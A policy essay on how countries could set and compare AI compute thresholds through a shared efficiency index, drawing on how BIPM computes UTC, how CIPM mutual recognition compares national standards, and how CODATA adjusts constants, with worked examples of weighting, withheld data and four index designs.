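Countries accept different levels of risk in medicines, food and nuclear power, and there is no obvious reason AI should be an exception. A government that fears AI-assisted cyberattacks may want to examine models that another government would leave alone. It may also have more inspectors, or a public that trusts AI companies less. A single worldwide threshold would not allow for these differences.

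Differences in thresholds are easier to interpret when countries use the same index. If two countries set thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP on the same index, anyone can see that the first has chosen to be ten times stricter, and its citizens can argue about whether that is wise. If their indices also differ, it is hard to tell how much of the gap reflects a choice about risk and how much comes from the tests, the data or the counting rules.

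A country worried mainly about cyberattacks has good reason to measure how quickly efficiency is rising at hacking tasks, while a country worried about biological weapons has good reason to measure a different capability. Their indices would differ because they track different dangers. That is defensible if each government names the capability it is tracking and would keep the same test when the results became inconvenient. Two different values for what is supposed to be the same measurement are harder to defend.

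A government that only wants stricter rules should lower the base threshold, T0, rather than exaggerate the growth rate, because the effect of exaggeration compounds. Halving T0 keeps the threshold at half of what it would otherwise be. If the government instead keeps T0 and uses an index that grows fourfold a year when the evidence supports threefold, the threshold is 25% too low after one year, less than half of what it should be after three years, and less than a quarter of what it should be after five.

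## Arrangements that keep national measurements comparable

National laboratories measure time, mass and many other quantities for themselves, yet a second or a kilogram is nearly the same in every country. Three arrangements help keep these measurements comparable. Coordinated Universal Time combines national clocks into one scale, a mutual recognition arrangement shows how far national standards differ, and the scientific committee CODATA recommends values for physical constants. Each suggests a different way to handle national efficiency indexes.

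### Coordinated Universal Time

Civil time in most countries follows Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), an intergovernmental body near Paris, computes UTC from clocks in national laboratories. UTC is a calculated result with no signal of its own, as Ortiz, de Carlos-López and colleagues (2025) explain in *Performance Estimation of UTC and Several UTC(k) Realizations*. Each laboratory therefore keeps a local version, written UTC(k), that people can use.

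About 420 atomic clocks in 85 laboratories contribute, according to Panfilo, in *UTC and UTCr algorithms*, a BIPM tutorial. The calculation starts with a weighted average:

average time = Σ w × (h + p)

Here h is a clock's reading, p is a correction for the drift BIPM expects in that clock, and w is the clock's weight. The weights add up to 1. BIPM then compares the average with about 26 especially accurate frequency standards and adjusts the average's rate if necessary. Finally, it applies the leap seconds that have kept UTC close to the Earth's rotation.

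More predictable clocks get more weight, but no clock's weight may exceed 6/N, where N is the number of clocks, or about 1.4% with 420 clocks. The cap applies to each clock, not to each country, so a laboratory with many good clocks can still have a large share. In July 2025 China's National Time Service Center had 21% of the weight, Russia's time laboratory 19% and the US Naval Observatory 15%. Three rival powers supplied more than half the weight in a time scale they all use, which is encouraging for an index that would need both American and Chinese data.

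BIPM publishes the results in a monthly bulletin, *Circular T*, which has appeared since March 1988. It gives the difference between UTC and each laboratory's version of UTC at five-day intervals. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stayed within a nanosecond of UTC, while a Hungarian laboratory was more than 6,000 nanoseconds away, according to BIPM's *Key comparison CCTF-K001.UTC* (2026). Anyone who knows the offset can correct for it, so a laboratory can be useful without matching UTC exactly.

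UTC is a recommended reference, so each country decides its own legal time and each laboratory chooses how closely to follow UTC. Still, Ortiz and colleagues found that the offsets of ten laboratories from UTC shrank at least tenfold in 25 years. Better clocks helped, as did BIPM's introduction of a provisional weekly version of UTC, which let laboratories such as NIST adjust their time more often.

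The best-known problem with UTC came from a convention, the leap second. Timekeepers have added 27 leap seconds since 1972, and these can cause faults in systems that need continuous time, such as power grids and telecommunications. On 15 October 2026 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, where BIPM's member governments meet, voted to stop adding leap seconds from 20 May 2027, according to Xinhua's *La CGPM décide de mettre en œuvre un UTC continu* (2026). The permitted gap between UTC and the Earth's rotation will grow from 0.9 seconds to an hour, as 罗 (2026) reports in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*. Governments set the convention and BIPM calculates the monthly values, much like the division of work suggested earlier for an efficiency index. But the conference meets only every four to six years, which would be too slow for replacing outdated AI benchmarks.

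A custodian could directly copy how BIPM handles revisions. BIPM computes the atomic time behind UTC in near real time and never corrects past values. Once a year it also calculates a separate scale for scientific use from all the data then available, and each new version replaces the last. A custodian could keep a legal series, whose past values stay fixed so that developers can rely on them, and a research series that is revised as new evidence arrives. If the research series showed that the legal series had risen too fast, the custodian could slow the legal series' later growth until the two matched.

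It could also introduce new methods as cautiously as BIPM does. According to Panfilo, before BIPM changed the weekly version's algorithm in July 2025, it tried the new one on a year of data and then ran both in parallel. For an index, a parallel run would let developers see which models a new method would bring under the law before the method took effect.

### Mutual recognition of national standards

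In 1999 the directors of national measurement institutes began signing the *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), an arrangement of the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which supervises BIPM. Institutes in the arrangement recognise one another's certificates, so a manufacturer whose instrument has been calibrated at home should not need to have it calibrated again abroad. By January 2021 the arrangement covered 258 institutes, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021).

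The evidence comes mainly from key comparisons, in which several institutes measure the same thing, such as a metal weight that travels from one laboratory to the next. The organisers calculate a reference value from the results. An institute's degree of equivalence is its difference from that value, together with the uncertainty of the difference:

d = x − x_ref

Suppose national AI institutes tested the same model and the reference score was 62%. An institute that measured 66% would have a degree of equivalence of +4 points. If the uncertainty in that difference were 5 points, chance could easily explain it, but if the uncertainty were only 1 point, the institute would need to look for a fault in its procedure.

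Sometimes the organisers decide for technical reasons that no reference value is appropriate, and publish only the differences between pairs of institutes, according to BIPM guidance. This option would suit AI, where institutes might agree to compare results long before they agreed on which result was right.

BIPM's *CIPM MRA Review* (2015) reports that peers also review institutes' quality systems and declared capabilities, and that the results go into a public database. Institute directors, rather than governments, sign the arrangement. According to a BIPM summary, its purpose is to give governments a "secure technical foundation" for wider agreements on trade and regulation. A regulator still needs authority under its own law to accept a foreign certificate.

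Mutual recognition makes disagreement visible without removing it. The monthly UTC offsets count as a key comparison, and the Hungarian laboratory takes part despite its offset of 6,000 nanoseconds. The arrangement also takes a lot of work. By 2016 the database held almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 declared capabilities, according to the CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016). AI institutes would have to repeat their comparisons far more often. A comparison of metal weights can stay relevant for years, but one that used a chatbot from 2024 would reveal little about how well institutes test the AI agents of 2026.

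### CODATA's recommended constants

CODATA, the Committee on Data of the International Science Council, recommends values for constants such as the mass of the electron. Its task group uses the equations of physics to combine results from different kinds of experiment, rather than asking laboratories to measure the same object (Mohr, Newell and colleagues, 2024, *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*).

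The group uses least squares, which means finding the set of constants that makes this total as small as possible:

χ² = Σ ((measured value − predicted value) / stated uncertainty)²

A precise measurement gets more weight than a less precise one. If the stated uncertainties are realistic, χ² should be close to the number of measurements minus the number of constants. The 2022 adjustment had 133 measurements and 79 constants, so χ² should have been about 54. The first calculation gave 106.1, according to a BIPM summary. A value that high would occur by chance only about three times in 100,000, so some of the measurements had to be less accurate than their stated uncertainties implied.

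The group responded by enlarging the uncertainties of conflicting results until the results were compatible. It multiplied the uncertainties by 1.7 or 2.5 for several sets of data, and by 3.9 for the gravitational constant, G. This gives users a value and a warning that the measurements behind it disagree, but it does not show which experiment went wrong. G kept the same value and the same factor of 3.9 as in 2018 because there were no relevant new measurements.

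CODATA's values have no legal force of their own. Scientists adopt them because everyone else does, and because shared values make results easier to compare. *Physical Constants* (Robinson and Zyla, 2026), a standard reference table for particle physicists, takes most of its constants from CODATA's 2022 adjustment. An efficiency index could also begin as a number that researchers and regulators use voluntarily.

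The group sets a fixed closing date for data. The 2022 adjustment used all data available by 31 December 2022, so nobody could delay it to wait for a favourable study. But the paper came out 20 months later, in August 2024, and adjustments are four years apart. If the compute needed for a given AI capability halves every eight months, it falls almost sixfold in 20 months. An AI index would also need a fixed closing date, but with a shorter wait for results.

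### Three countries and one average

Suppose countries A, B and C each estimate how fast efficiency is growing. A finds that it doubles every year, B that it quadruples and C that it rises eightfold. Because growth compounds, the custodian averages the estimates on a logarithmic scale. Doublings are the easiest unit to use, so the three estimates become 1, 2 and 3 doublings a year.

A and B each state an uncertainty of 0.5 doublings, and C states 1. The custodian weights each estimate by 1 divided by its uncertainty squared, which gives weights of 4, 4 and 1:

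(4 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 1 × 3) / 9 = 1.67 doublings a year

That equals growth of about 3.2-fold (2^1.67) a year. The table shows how far each country's estimate is above or below the average, and how a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP would change under that estimate.

| | Yearly factor | Doublings a year | Share of weight | Offset (doublings) | Threshold after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
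| Country A | 2 | 1 | 44% | −0.67 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Country B | 4 | 2 | 44% | +0.33 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Country C | 8 | 3 | 11% | +1.33 | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| Average | 3.2 | 1.67 | | 0 | 3.1 × 10^24 |

After three years, small offsets would make A's threshold four times the one based on the average and C's a sixteenth of it.

The formula gives the average an uncertainty of 0.33 doublings, which is too small because χ² is 4, when three estimates of one quantity should give about 2. The custodian could follow CODATA's approach and multiply the uncertainty by √(4/2), or 1.41, which raises it to 0.47 doublings. The yearly factor would then lie between about 2.3 and 4.4. Even this range assumes that the estimates are independent, which they would not be if all three countries took their compute figures from Epoch AI.

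### Withheld data and exaggerated confidence

If country C stops sending data, the average of A and B is 1.5 doublings a year. After three years, the threshold would be 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 40% higher than before. If A withdraws instead, the average rises to 2.2 doublings and the threshold falls to 1.0 × 10^24. A country that wants light regulation therefore gains by withholding evidence of fast progress. Its government does not have to falsify anything, and the custodian might not know what the missing data would have shown.

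Missing data is routine in timekeeping, usually for innocent reasons. Collini's *How UTC is computed* reports that in a typical month BIPM reminds 10 to 15 laboratories to send their data, and five to seven still have gaps when its bulletin, Circular T, comes out. BIPM drops a laboratory from the bulletin after a year without data. It also corrects for the clocks' expected drift, which keeps the time scale from jumping when a clock joins or leaves.

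An efficiency custodian could carry C's last estimate forward for a fixed period, which would keep the average at 1.67 doublings. If C still sent nothing, the custodian could drop C but leave the index at its current level, so that the removal affected only later growth. Carrying an estimate forward is riskier than predicting a clock because a new training method can change the rate of progress within months.

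A country could also increase its weight by understating its uncertainty. If A claims an uncertainty of 0.1 doublings instead of 0.5, its weight rises from 4 to 100, or 95% of the total, and the average drops to 1.06 doublings a year. The threshold after three years would then be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 3.5 times higher than if A had reported its uncertainty honestly, even though its estimate has not changed.

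Capping each country's weight limits the damage. *Upper Limit of Weights in TAI Computation* discusses this approach for clocks, where no clock contributes more than a set fraction of the total weight. If the custodian limited each country to half of the total, A would have 50%, B 40% and C 10%. The average would be 1.6 doublings and the threshold 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, only 15% above the honest result.

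BIPM also judges clocks by their behaviour over the past year rather than by laboratories' claims about their quality. A custodian could similarly check how well each country's last estimate predicted the performance of new models. It could not simply reward steadiness, because a government that reported a doubling every year, whatever happened, would look perfectly predictable. BIPM can detect a steady error in the clock average by comparing that average with the best frequency standards, but AI has no equivalent standard for efficiency.

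### Four designs for an efficiency index

A custodian could combine national work on efficiency in at least four ways:

- **A central index.** The custodian publishes one value, and every country uses it.
- **A common method.** Each country applies the same instructions to its own data, as with the IPCC's guidelines for emission inventories.
- **A certified range.** The custodian publishes an upper and a lower limit, and each country picks a value between them.
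- **Offsets only.** Countries keep their own indexes, and the custodian publishes how far apart they are.

The next table shows these designs applied to the three countries, assuming that a common method would halve each country's offset and that a country whose value is outside the certified range of 2.3 to 4.4 would choose the nearer limit.

| Design | A's threshold after three years (FLOP) | B's threshold | C's threshold | Highest divided by lowest |
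|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central index | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1 |
| Common method | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^23 | 8 |
| Certified range | 8.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7 |
| Offsets only | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 64 |

Only the central index removes the differences completely, but it requires the most work from the custodian, which has to obtain data from every important country, choose the weights and conventions, publish on time and answer developers who dispute the result. Countries also have to accept a number that might be far from their own.

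A common method lets countries keep confidential figures within their borders. The custodian writes the instructions, keeps them current and checks that national teams follow them, much as the OECD already does for statistics on research spending. The drawback is that national data differ even under the same method. A country with no large developers would have almost nothing to put into the formula and would need to use another country's value.

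A certified range reflects the state of the science better than a single number, since the custodian doesn't have to claim to know the exact rate. It also leaves governments some choice. But disputes over the rate would become disputes over the limits of the range. Most countries with a strong preference would pick one end, so whoever set the limits would in effect set those countries' thresholds. The range also has to be fairly narrow, because one that covered every published central estimate would hardly constrain anyone.

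Publishing offsets is the least demanding arrangement for everyone. The custodian organises comparisons and reports the results without having to say whose index is correct. It could report that B's estimate is one doubling a year above A's and one below C's, without calculating an average. The United States and China could both take part without accepting an outside authority over their laws. Divergence would continue, but legislators could see how much of it came from the indexes.

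Offsets are therefore the sensible place to start, and the comparisons would inform the other designs. A common method would be worth negotiating if differences shrank once countries used the same tests. If they stayed large, a single average would hide a disagreement that legislators ought to know about. The offsets cannot be counted on to shrink on their own, as they did for clocks, because time laboratories want to be close to UTC, while a government may have commercial reasons to stay away from the average.

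### Whether training methods can be compared at all

One objection to applying these arrangements to AI is that they depend on clocks being easy to compare. Laboratories can compare two clocks through satellite signals to within a few nanoseconds, and both clocks measure time in the same unit. Nobody can compare two companies' training methods this way, because the methods are secret and their benefits depend on the scale of the training run.

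Institutes could compare most stages of an efficiency estimate without learning any company's secrets, though the objection does apply to the methods themselves.

| Stage | What every institute would receive | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Testing capability | The same model with published weights | Differences caused by instructions, tools and scoring |
| Counting compute | The same invented training records, with failed runs and synthetic data | Differences in what each country counts |
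| Fitting a growth rate | The same table of scores, dates and compute | Differences caused by the statistical formula |
| Training at small scale | The same data and target error | Differences in how institutes run experiments |

For the first stage, a model file has one advantage over a travelling metal weight, because every copy is identical and none wears out. National institutes have already tested a shared model in their joint exercises. The second and third stages would need little more than a spreadsheet and some staff time. Small training runs are also affordable, although their results may not hold at larger scales.

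CODATA's work shows that scientists can also reconcile measurements of very different kinds, provided they trust the equations that connect them. Physicists have tested their equations for decades, but AI researchers still disagree about the formula that relates capability to compute. A least-squares calculation would still produce a value for the index, but an error in the formula would affect every estimate that relied on it, and enlarging the uncertainties might not cover the error.

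Even after these comparisons, each country would still have different confidential data from its own developers. An institute could prove that it tests models and counts FLOP correctly, then apply those skills to records that nobody outside the country can see. Timekeeping has a milder version of this problem. BIPM also relies on files that laboratories send it, but other laboratories can check a clock's signal from abroad, and a country gains little by misreporting it. For training records, the custodian would need audits by outside inspectors, or at least a rule that gives less weight to evidence only one government has seen.
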